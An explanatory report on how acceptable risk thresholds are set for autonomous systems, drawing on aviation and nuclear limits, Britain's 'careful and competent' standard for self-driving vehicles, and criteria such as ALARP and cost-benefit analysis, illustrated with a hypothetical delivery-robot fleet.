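# Setting acceptable risk thresholds for autonomous AI systems: standards, liability and market pressure

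## What a risk threshold is and why autonomous systems need one

A risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, above which a system may not operate or its maker must change it. Regulators have used such thresholds for decades in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Autonomous systems, from driverless taxis to software that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, need them too, because some will injure people or cause other losses however carefully their makers build them. Somebody therefore has to decide, before these systems go into use, how much harm is acceptable.

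The vocabulary comes from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy robot moving along a pavement. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines it broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses, while the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 limits it to harm. The safety definition is the useful one for machines that can kill people. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures. A risk criterion is the principle by which someone judges a risk acceptable, such as "no worse than a human driver". A risk threshold turns that principle into a level that a system's risk either stays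 within or exceeds.

In a hypothetical city, 200,000 residents share the streets with a company's delivery robots. The company's engineers expect the fleet to kill 0.4 people a year, or two every five years. A second brake on every robot would halve the deaths and cost $1.5 million a year. The moving robots are the hazard, and the residual risk is 0.4 expected deaths a year with one brake and 0.2 with two. These figures don't determine whether the company should run the fleet at all, or with which brakes.

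### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Risk management standards separate risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which compares that estimate with criteria chosen beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable. More data on the robots might move the estimate from 0.4 deaths to 0.3 or 0.6, but no amount of data can show that 0.4 is acceptable, because that depends on what the deliveries are worth, who bears the danger and what the alternatives are.

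Britain's nuclear industry faced this distinction in the 1980s. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. He held that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. HSE's resulting guidance described this attitude to industrial risk, and the word "tolerable" in particular, as new.

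In practice the two stages are not fully independent. Before measuring anything, an analyst has to choose whether to count deaths or all injuries, whether to consider the average resident or the most exposed one, and whether to measure risk per hour of operation or per year. These choices can determine whether the risk is judged acceptable, as two well-known thresholds from older industries show.

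### One in a billion, one in ten thousand, one in a million

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on certifying large aircraft, limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight-hour. "Catastrophic" means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, and an airliner can have many, so the figure is not a permitted rate of crashes.

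An appendix to the guidance traces where the number came from. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight-hours. They estimated roughly that 10% of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which left one in ten million for all the systems together. Checking every hazard against that collective total proved onerous, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

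10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

An aircraft with 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would therefore suffer a catastrophic systems failure about once in ten million flight-hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for a single condition. The FAA writes that the values are not accident-rate goals. Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough on its own. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and a low calculated probability does not suffice if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

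The nuclear figures instead limit one person's chance of dying in a year. ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses boundaries that HSE drew for industrial risk in general. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the risk is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP rule). Workers have the same lower boundary, but their upper one is 1 in 1,000. When ONR applies the public figures to nuclear accidents, it adds up the risk from all potential accidents on a site for the hypothetical person outside the site who is most at risk.

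Secondary sources sometimes confuse these units. Ziosi and colleagues give the nuclear limits "per plant-year", whereas ONR's text sets them per person per year. The two units give very different results for the delivery fleet. Spread over 200,000 residents, 0.4 deaths a year is an average individual risk of 2 in a million, which is one-fiftieth of the unacceptable limit and twice the broadly acceptable one. If the unacceptable limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to deaths per fleet per year, the fleet's 0.4 deaths would be 4,000 times the limit. The per-person average still somewhat understates the risk by ONR's measure, because ONR looks at the most exposed person. A resident who met the robots fifty times as often as the average would be at the unacceptable limit.

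Individual risk also doesn't reflect how many people an accident could kill, since it stays the same whether a thousand people or a million live within reach. ONR therefore has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more. The total probability of such accidents at a site should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and if it is below 1 in 10 million a year, ONR's inspectors need not press for further reductions.

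None of these risk figures is a legal limit. ONR describes the framework as an aid to inspectors' judgement, with no legal status of its own. Operators have a legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even below the lower line. The framework is also under review. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 for accidents but renames the lower line the "regulatory focus level". ONR (2026) explained that inspectors should stop seeking improvements at this level and that operators should not treat it as a target. The same draft would raise the corresponding level for yearly radiation dose to people off the site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. ONR's reasons were the doses likely around nuclear sites, the accuracy of dose measurements and the need to use its attention proportionately. It cited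 no new finding about how harmful radiation is, so the change reflects evaluation much more than analysis. Ministers told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that an independent panel would review the tolerability framework, and ONR intends to update its own version after the panel reports.

### What autonomy changes

Aviation's numerical threshold works best for parts that fail at rates engineers can estimate. The FAA applies it only to "statistically controllable" hazards, and for complex, software-based systems the agency also relies on structured checks of how engineers specify, build and verify them. An autonomous system can cause harm by making a bad decision even when every part works.

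*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines an autonomous system as one that "makes decisions independently of human control", and treats autonomy as a spectrum. At the top, people hand over both the decision and the resulting action. A robotaxi belongs there. It corresponds to Level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation, where the system does all the driving within a limited area and handles failures itself, with no human driver to take over. A software agent also belongs there if it can act without asking. Such an agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by running code, sending messages, changing files or spending money. Its mistakes are more likely to lose people's data or money than to injure them, although that depends on what the agent controls.

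Systems that only advise sit lower on the spectrum. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis and leaves the decision to the doctor. They warn that busy clinicians may come to accept its recommendations without question, at which point the system is no longer advisory. The same could happen to someone who approves a software agent's actions one after another all day. A system's place on the spectrum therefore depends on how closely people check it in practice, as well as on the formal division of labour.

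The paper identifies three gaps that appear as systems become more autonomous. All three arise because the environment and the system are unpredictable and because people hand decisions over to the machine.

The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. A human driver will cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, and a car that never did so might surprise the drivers behind it and cause a rear-end collision. It is hard to specify exactly when the car may cross, and city streets keep producing new cases like this. An agent told to delete unused accounts faces a similar problem when it finds the account of an employee on long leave. Machine learning lets the system learn the behaviour from examples, but the developer still has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. Burton and colleagues give the example of a vision system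 that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, where it rates a road sign as more likely, though a person could hardly tell the frames apart.

This makes it hard to test a system against a specification. A threshold expressed in harm is less affected, because a death counts whether or not anyone foresaw the situation. Developers can also narrow the gap by restricting the system, such as by keeping a robotaxi to well-mapped districts or having it pull over when a situation is ambiguous. Each restriction makes the service less useful, and deciding how much usefulness to give up for how much safety again requires evaluation.

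The responsibility gap concerns moral blame. On a long-standing view that the paper traces to Aristotle, people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had relevant control over it and understood what they were doing, although negligent ignorance is no excuse. When a robotaxi hits a cyclist, the passenger had no control and the engineers may be unable to explain the decision even afterwards. The argument that nobody is to blame is strongest for a single crash and weaker for the decision to deploy the fleet, which identifiable people made, often with an estimate of the casualties in front of them. A written threshold makes those people answerable for a specific level of risk. Burton and colleagues suggest something similar for the design phase. Teams of engineers, lawyers and others, none with a personal stake in the result, would work through borderline cases until their judgements and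 principles were consistent, which could also help them agree on what counts as acceptably safe.

The liability gap concerns compensation, which the paper analyses under English law. If a courier negligently runs someone over in the course of the job, the employer has to pay, even if it did nothing wrong. If a robot runs someone over instead, the company is not liable in this way, because a robot is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. The victim has to prove that the company itself was careless or pursue the manufacturer, which Burton and colleagues expect to be difficult when the dangerous behaviour emerged after the sale. The victim may then bear some of the loss. This was the position in 2019, and legislatures can change such rules. The paper also notes that complying with recognised minimum standards is usually evidence that a manufacturer took reasonable care, but no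 such standards existed for autonomous systems.

### Releasing a system without a threshold

A company that launches the delivery robots accepts some level of risk, even if it would rather not name an acceptable number of deaths. Without the second brake, residents face 0.4 expected deaths a year, whether or not the board voted for that figure. If the company fits the brake first, it accepts 0.2, and if it never makes an estimate, it accepts whatever the true number is. Keeping the robots in the depot is also a decision about risk, because vans with human drivers will make the deliveries instead and will have accidents too. Announcing that no death is acceptable doesn't remove the need for a threshold. No fleet of moving vehicles can guarantee zero deaths, so any company that launches is using some other threshold.

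A risk level that nobody chose isn't a threshold, because it binds no one the next time. This is the main practical argument for writing one down. Ziosi and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise among developers of the most capable AI models, many of whom judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with every release, the total risk can climb without anyone noticing, because no single increase looks alarming. Ten releases in a row, each 10% riskier than the last, multiply the original risk by about 2.6.

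A more serious worry is that people will trust a numerical estimate too much or manipulate it to meet the threshold. ONR warns its inspectors against being drawn into arguments over small recalculations, because adjusting an estimate until it meets the threshold does not make a plant safer. Risk estimates for general-purpose AI models are so uncertain that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. These are good reasons to keep a margin below the risk threshold and to check how reliable the estimate is, but a threshold is still needed because someone has to decide whether to release the system.

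Setting a threshold and keeping to it involves these steps:

1. Decide who sets the threshold, and whose harm counts.
2. Choose the criterion that makes a risk acceptable.
3. Write the criterion as a number, and state what it counts: per person, per hour, per system or per year.
4. Identify the hazards, estimate the residual risk and test the system against the number.
5. Release the system, change it or hold it back.
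6. Watch what happens in use, and revise the system or the threshold when the evidence changes.

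## Deciding who sets the threshold

The company behind the delivery robots would pay $1.5 million a year for the second brake, but the people it saved would be residents, many of whom have never ordered a delivery. The company's board, the city council and a committee of brake engineers could all accept the estimate of 0.4 deaths a year and still choose different limits, because they have different things to lose and answer to different people. The main candidates for setting the limit compare roughly as follows.

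| Who decides | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its own system best | Earns money from release and pays for safeguards | To owners and customers | Days or weeks |
| Standards committee | Pools expertise from many firms | Many members work for companies that must comply | Little, since nobody elects it | Often years |
| Regulator or minister | Specialist staff, but depends on developers' data | May also have the task of promoting the industry | To parliament and the courts | Months to years |
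| Legislature | Broad, seldom technical | Lobbying | To voters | Often years |
| Court | What the parties prove in one case | Usually little | Published reasons and appeals | Often years, and usually after the harm |
| Affected public | Knows its own priorities and its local streets | Some people gain from the service, others only bear its risk | To nobody but itself | Months for a citizens' panel |

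The developer's knowledge is hard to replace, because the developer holds the test logs and the records of near misses, and a regulator mostly sees what the developer sends. But every month of delay costs the developer revenue, so it has a reason to read ambiguous results favourably. Standards committees dilute any one firm's interest, although the firms still share an interest in rules that are cheap to meet. These committees can have a lot of influence, as in the European Union, where they are writing the technical standards for the AI Act.

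Legislatures have the best claim to decide how many deaths to accept in exchange for a new service, because voters can remove their members. But they rarely write detailed limits, and companies try to influence what they do write. Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, has drafted a bill, for example.

Somebody has to define who is affected before the affected public can set the threshold, which complicates what may seem the fairest option. For example, a vote among the robots' customers would leave out most pedestrians, while one among residents would leave out commuters who walk the same streets. No candidate for setting the threshold meets every criterion, so governments usually split the task.

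### Who estimates and who decides

The common approach is for experts to estimate the risk and for an elected body, or a minister answerable to one, to decide how much is acceptable. The US National Research Council's influential *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it.

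The philosopher Richard Rudner had already raised the main objection in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, the experts make a value judgement before any politician sees their figure.

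Suppose the delivery fleet's robots have never killed anyone, and the engineers extrapolate from minor collisions. Their estimate ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 deaths a year, depending on the share of collisions they assume would be fatal, and their best guess is 0.4. The city council has set a limit of 0.5. The fleet passes if the engineers report their best guess, but fails if they report the top of the range to be cautious. The engineers therefore decide whether the fleet passes when they choose which figure to send, even though the council thinks it has made that decision.

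Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each possibility is and leave the decision to others. In the example, the engineers would give the council the whole range. This helps a good deal, but the engineers still make value choices when they decide which collisions to count and which statistical model to trust. Rudner had anticipated the reply and pointed out that a scientist who states a probability has accepted that the probability is right.

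The objection shows that the estimate can't be value-free. It doesn't follow that the engineers should also choose the limit, since their expertise in collisions gives them no special authority over how many deaths a delivery service is worth. It would be better for the elected body to settle the most important conventions along with the limit. The council could require, for example, that the company's 95th-percentile estimate stay below 0.5 and count visitors as well as residents. The National Research Council made a similar recommendation in its report. It acknowledged that analysts must make choices where the science is inconclusive, and asked agencies to write guidelines for those choices in advance.

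### Two ways of learning what the public accepts

An elected body that wants to follow public opinion still has to find out what the public thinks. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from behaviour. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so he could estimate that balance from accident and economic statistics. For activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electricity, he compared deaths per person-hour of exposure with their benefit in money. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities by what participants spent on them, and that of involuntary activities by what they contributed to participants' income.

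Starr found that people accepted voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Accepted risk also rose steeply with benefit, roughly as its cube:

accepted risk ∝ benefit³

An activity with twice the benefit would therefore carry about eight times the risk. The death rate from disease appeared to serve as a yardstick for how much risk people would take on voluntarily. If these patterns held for autonomous vehicles, someone who chose to ride in a robotaxi might accept far more risk than a pedestrian who shared the street with it.

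The weak point of Starr's method is its assumption that people accept whatever risks they put up with. A commuter may drive an unsafe car because there is no bus, or without knowing that the car is unsafe. The method also needs a long record of behaviour, which a new technology doesn't have.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people directly instead. Seventy-six participants from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They also said whether each was safe enough, could acceptably be riskier, or should be safer, and by what factor.

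Participants considered most existing risks too high, which contradicts Starr's premise that society had already found an acceptable balance. Their judgements of existing risk had little systematic relationship to their judgements of benefit. But they did accept higher risks from activities they considered more beneficial, as Starr had thought. The risk they accepted also depended on whether exposure was voluntary and on other qualities, such as whether the risk was familiar, whether people could control it and how much they dreaded it.

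The survey's sample was small and unusually interested in public affairs, and participants could ask for a tenfold improvement without giving anything up. For the delivery fleet, that improvement would mean 0.04 deaths a year. A resident might ask for that, then change their mind after learning that the deliveries would go back to vans, which also kill people. Survey results are more useful when participants know the alternatives and have time to discuss them, which Britain tried to arrange when it set its standard for self-driving vehicles.

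### How Britain chose "careful and competent"

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend changes to the law, completed a four-year review of automated vehicles in January 2022. They had proposed three possible safety standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
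- safer, overall, than the average human driver

The average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone, so it is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver. The fault-accident standard looks the hardest to meet if taken literally, because a single at-fault crash would breach it.

According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper on the draft safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who replied to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the transport secretary, who would be legally required to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Several respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted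 that vehicles could meet even this one or that it would reduce collisions.

Parliament then put the phrase into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires the transport secretary to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles. Under section 1, the transport secretary must have particular regard to the statement when judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Section 38 adds a duty to assess each year how well the vehicles on the road perform against it. Parliament thus set a qualitative minimum, which the transport secretary can interpret or exceed in a statement that Parliament must approve.

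The department held a call for evidence on the principles in 2025. Its summary of the replies, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), counts 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Insurers sent nine, vehicle developers and manufacturers seven, and safety and road-user groups eleven. No disability group replied as an organisation. A call for evidence collects expertise and shows which interests object, but it reveals little about what most people would accept.

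### What participants in the workshops said

The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops with 84 participants to hear from the public more directly. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in Leicester, Stirling and the area around the Norfolk village of Acle. They heard from an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed road scenarios. The department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) says the participants were not a representative sample of the country.

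Workshop participants largely agreed that government should set the benchmark, and nobody suggested leaving it to private companies. They also distrusted manufacturers' own safety claims. When a survey after the workshops asked what would best show that a vehicle was safe, 35 of 84 respondents chose independent certification or audit, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

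The share of those surveyed who called the benchmark reasonable rose from 37.9% before the process to 72.6% afterwards. The share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%, and the remaining 10.7% said afterwards that it was not reasonable.

This increase is a weaker endorsement than it seems. The facilitators used a graph that placed careful and competent driving above average driving, and participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was higher. They still disagreed about how much higher. One person said that half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others thought the standard should match the best 5%. The researchers recommended criteria that would set the benchmark at the level of the very best drivers. In its draft, the government promises only something better than average, so participants who approved of the benchmark may have had a stricter standard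 in mind than the one they will get.

Drivers and non-drivers also held different views. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were already careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and some of them said they felt unsafe in their own area. Non-drivers encounter cars mainly as pedestrians, cyclists and passengers. If a government consulted only motorists, it would probably hear a more favourable account of human driving, and a comparison with human drivers would then sound more reassuring than it does to non-drivers.

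### Ten principles and no number

The draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, contains ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law, stay under control, respond to hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions and behave predictably. They should improve safety for all road users, interact safely with them and with the emergency services, operate only within their design limits and suit the territory where they drive.

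Two of these principles involve choices about whose harm counts and what to compare it with. Vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so fewer deaths among car passengers would not automatically excuse more deaths among cyclists. In the call for evidence, 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question had supported a principle on equality and fairness. Under the draft, any comparison with human driving should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Leaving out drunk and distracted drivers makes the comparison group safer and the standard harder to meet. Rudner's argument gives reason to expect this kind of value choice inside an estimate, but here a minister makes it openly.

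Some participants and respondents suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport decided against one, mainly because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Collision rates also differ between types of road, and crash data become available only after the minister has authorised a vehicle. The department therefore relies on behaviour that officials can test before authorisation. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such a driver. That is plausible but unproven, since a vehicle could behave well in every test and still make a rare, fatal mistake on the road. The annual assessment is supposed to show whether the assumption holds.

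### Whether to go above "careful and competent"

The Act would have allowed the minister to choose a higher standard. According to the Department for Transport's summary, supporters of a higher standard argued that "careful and competent" isn't especially demanding even for people, and that adopting it implies accepting the current number of road deaths. Automated vehicles can look in every direction at once and never get tired, so these respondents thought it unambitious to ask only that they match a good human driver. They also expected people to forgive machines less readily than drivers. The consultation paper cites supporting research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

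Opponents replied that a higher standard would bring longer checks and higher costs, which could keep smaller companies out and delay vehicles that would save lives. An extremely cautious vehicle might also frustrate the people driving behind it. The government also gave weight to international alignment. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses a similar standard, and a stricter British rule would add requirements for companies that already comply with it. Ministers also objected that nobody had defined "higher than careful and competent".

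The lack of a definition is the least convincing of these reasons, because the call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. The argument about delay is better, but it depends on how long the delay would be and how many lives early vehicles would save, and the department estimates neither in its paper. The department cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. If Waymo's vehicles perform as well in Britain, a higher standard might not delay them much, though it could still delay weaker competitors. The government nevertheless set its minimum at the safety level of careful and competent drivers, calling this an appropriate balance between road safety and early deployment.

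### After the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the transport-technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) a day later. ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. Participants in the public workshops had wanted much the same, so the draft's vagueness concerns both industry and the public.

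The Institute of the Motor Industry, a professional body, objected to a different gap in the draft, the lack of competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate driverless vehicles (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). MPs debated the regulation of these vehicles on 25 November, and the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that regulators would keep monitoring them once they were on the road.

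The principles were still a draft at that point. The minister Simon Lightwood had said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the government would seek Parliament's approval for them in 2027. In an earlier parliamentary answer, *Driverless Vehicles* (Lightwood, 2025), he had said that the whole Act should be in force in the second half of 2027. The process will have taken about nine years from the start of the Law Commissions' review.

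The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) reports that several firms hoped to launch driverless passenger services in London before the end of 2026. They can do so under a separate permit scheme, and two government agencies have already written driving competencies for assessing such pilots. Officials may therefore set the first limit that applies to paying passengers before Parliament has approved the principles.

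The committee's main complaint is that central government issues the permits, although it needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. The committee wants TfL to have that power itself, as it already does for taxis. It heard evidence that vehicles hesitate or make unexpected manoeuvres, and it doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. It also wants TfL to consider bus delays, wheelchair access and the livelihoods of private hire drivers before consenting. A city government has good reason to care about these effects, which national crash statistics would not show. But if every city set its own safety standard, manufacturers would have to prove the same vehicle safe repeatedly. Having the national government set the minimum standard and the city set the conditions of service would avoid much of that duplication.

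### Asking a court to halt development

People who consider a risk unacceptable can also ask a court to intervene, particularly where no legislature or regulator has set a limit. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (*Claims Journal*, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

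Those warnings help the plaintiffs estimate the risk, since the companies can't easily dismiss what their own executives have said, but they don't establish how much risk is too much. California's legislators wrote the business-practices laws for commerce in general, and a judge has to decide whether these companies broke them. The judge will hear from the parties and their experts, but cannot organise six public workshops or weigh the interests of everyone the models might help or harm. Yet an order to stop would affect people far outside California. The plaintiffs could also lose on a procedural point, without the court finding the risk acceptable.

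A court does have one advantage over most other candidates: it can order companies to hand over internal documents. If the case gets that far, the plaintiffs may obtain unpublished risk assessments, and legislators could use any that become public even if the judge refuses to halt development.

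## Choosing a criterion for acceptable risk

A council that wants to limit the danger from delivery robots needs a criterion for acceptable risk before it can set a threshold. Five are in common use: a fixed limit on risk, cost-benefit analysis, Britain's rule that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the French rule that a new system be at least as safe as what it replaces, and the requirement that a system save more lives than it takes. These criteria can lead to opposite decisions about the same fleet.

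In this invented example, a fleet of delivery robots is expected to cause 0.4 deaths a year, and a $1.5 million brake would halve that number. The human couriers whom the robots replace cause 0.3 deaths a year, and the council values each death averted at $2 million.

| Criterion | One brake (0.4 deaths a year) | Two brakes (0.2 deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the average resident | Passes, at 2 in a million | Passes, at 1 in a million |
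| Fixed limit of 1 in a million a year for the average resident | Fails | Just passes |
| Cost-benefit analysis of the brake | Passes | Passes, but the brake costs more than it gains |
| ALARP, disproportion factor of 3 | Passes | Passes, with more safety than the rule demands |
| ALARP, disproportion factor of 10 | Fails | Passes, unless other worthwhile measures remain |
| At least as good as the couriers | Fails | Passes |
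| Positive balance of lives | Fails, with 0.1 more deaths a year | Passes, with 0.1 fewer |

### A fixed limit

ONR takes its upper and lower limits from HSE. HSE's 1992 document on nuclear power stations defined three regions of risk, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the framework to other industries. The boundaries are based on comparisons with risks people already face. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025) describes an unacceptable risk as one too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing or mining. Broadly acceptable risks are similar to those of crossing the road or taking a train.

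A fixed limit gives everyone the same minimum protection, however profitable the system is, and engineers know the target before they start designing. But it gives a company no reason to do better than the limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, deaths from the robots could rise from 0.4 to 20 a year before the average resident's risk reached it. A limit of 1 in a million would force the company to fit the second brake, but would do so whether the brake cost $1.5 million or $150 million a year.

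Companies also have an interest in where the limit is set. In a slide presentation, Norway's petroleum safety regulator (PTIL/PSA) calls weak criteria the right choice from a business perspective and warns that fixed criteria generally don't stimulate continuous improvement. Its alternative is ALARP, but it says ALARP rarely works as intended unless someone also regulates the process behind it.

### Plain cost-benefit analysis

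Another approach is to weigh the benefit of a safety measure against its cost. Köhler and Høj's *Introduction to Acceptance Criteria* describes accepting a risk as a choice among alternatives, which the decision-maker should compare by expected value. The second brake averts 0.2 deaths a year, worth $0.4 million at the council's valuation, and costs $1.5 million, so by this criterion the company should leave it off. The company should add the brake if the council values a death averted at more than $7.5 million, so the decision depends as much on the valuation as on the engineers' estimate.

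The argument for the method is that money spent on one safety measure isn't available for another. If $1.5 million a year could pay for safer crossings that prevented one death a year, the crossings would save five times as many lives as the brake. This argument is much weaker if the company would keep the money instead of spending it on another safety measure.

Cost-benefit analysis also allows convenience to outweigh deaths. Replacing the couriers with single-brake robots adds 0.1 deaths a year, which the council would count as a loss of $0.2 million. The launch would pass if customers gained more than that from cheaper deliveries, even if the residents who died had never ordered anything, because the calculation gives a dollar of benefit to customers the same weight as a dollar of risk to pedestrians.

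### ALARP and gross disproportion

ALARP also weighs cost against risk, but it favours safety. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. As HSE recounts, Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes the duty only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

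HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into a ratio. A company may leave out a measure if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The brake's ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.4 = 3.75, so ALARP requires the brake with a factor of 10 but not with a factor of 3. Plain cost-benefit analysis is the same test with a factor of 1.

No court has settled the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. Inspectors start from figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. Pedestrians are members of the public, so the factor for the robots is between 2 and 10. The average resident's risk of 2 in a million is near the bottom of the tolerable range, which suggests a factor near 2, and at that factor a second brake would not be required. But HSE, like ONR, may look at the most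 exposed person instead, whose risk could justify a much higher factor.

Several details can change the result:

- Safety benefits include injuries as well as deaths. If the brake also prevented injuries worth $0.2 million a year, the ratio would fall to 2.5.
- Savings to the company, such as fewer damaged robots, reduce the cost side.
- Retrofitting often costs more than designing a measure in. If building the brake into new robots cost only $0.7 million a year, the ratio would be 1.75, and the company would have to include it even with a factor of 2.
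- A company's inability to pay doesn't count. ONR holds all operators to the same standard, whatever their size.

Because safety features cost more to add after launch, companies have a reason to delay them. A company that launches without the brake can later argue, perhaps correctly, that adding it has become too expensive. Regulators can reduce this problem by examining the design before launch, when changes are cheapest.

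For familiar hazards, inspectors seldom need the ratio. They look first for relevant good practice, meaning measures they already accept as sufficient in similar circumstances. If two brakes were accepted good practice for delivery robots, the company couldn't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify fitting only one unless its alternative were at least as safe. But there may be no accepted good practice for new autonomous systems, and HSE cautions that even a universal industry practice may not be good enough.

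ALARP leaves two questions open. The first is whether the robots should be on the streets at all. HSE says it could not reject a design essential to a business in order to stop the business going ahead. It could only ask how to reduce the design's risks, though it expects such cases to be rare. The second is whether the remaining risk is tolerable. ONR treats this as separate from the legal duty, because a company may have done everything reasonably practicable and still leave someone in unacceptable danger. Under ALARP alone, a very dangerous system would be acceptable if it were very expensive to improve, so an upper limit on risk is also needed.

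The rule's flexibility also creates uncertainty about how to apply it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* acknowledges that this uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects in the nuclear industry. A fixed factor would make decisions more predictable, but safety would no longer get more weight when the danger is greater, a feature Tucker thought important.

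### At least as good as what it replaces

French transport law judges acceptable risk by comparison with existing systems. This principle is called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), or GAME, from *globalement au moins équivalent* ("overall at least equivalent"). *Risk Assessment*, by Haugen and Rausand, lists both among the common principles for accepting risk. According to STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, a decree of 9 May 2003 made GAME a legal requirement for urban guided transport such as metros and trams. The rule now also covers automated road transport, including the carriage of goods.

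If the couriers are the baseline, the fleet fails with one brake, at 0.4 deaths against the couriers' 0.3, and passes with two. This criterion is attractive because nobody has to put a price on a life or choose an acceptable number of deaths without a reference point. Residents can also understand the promise that the new service will be no more dangerous than the old one.

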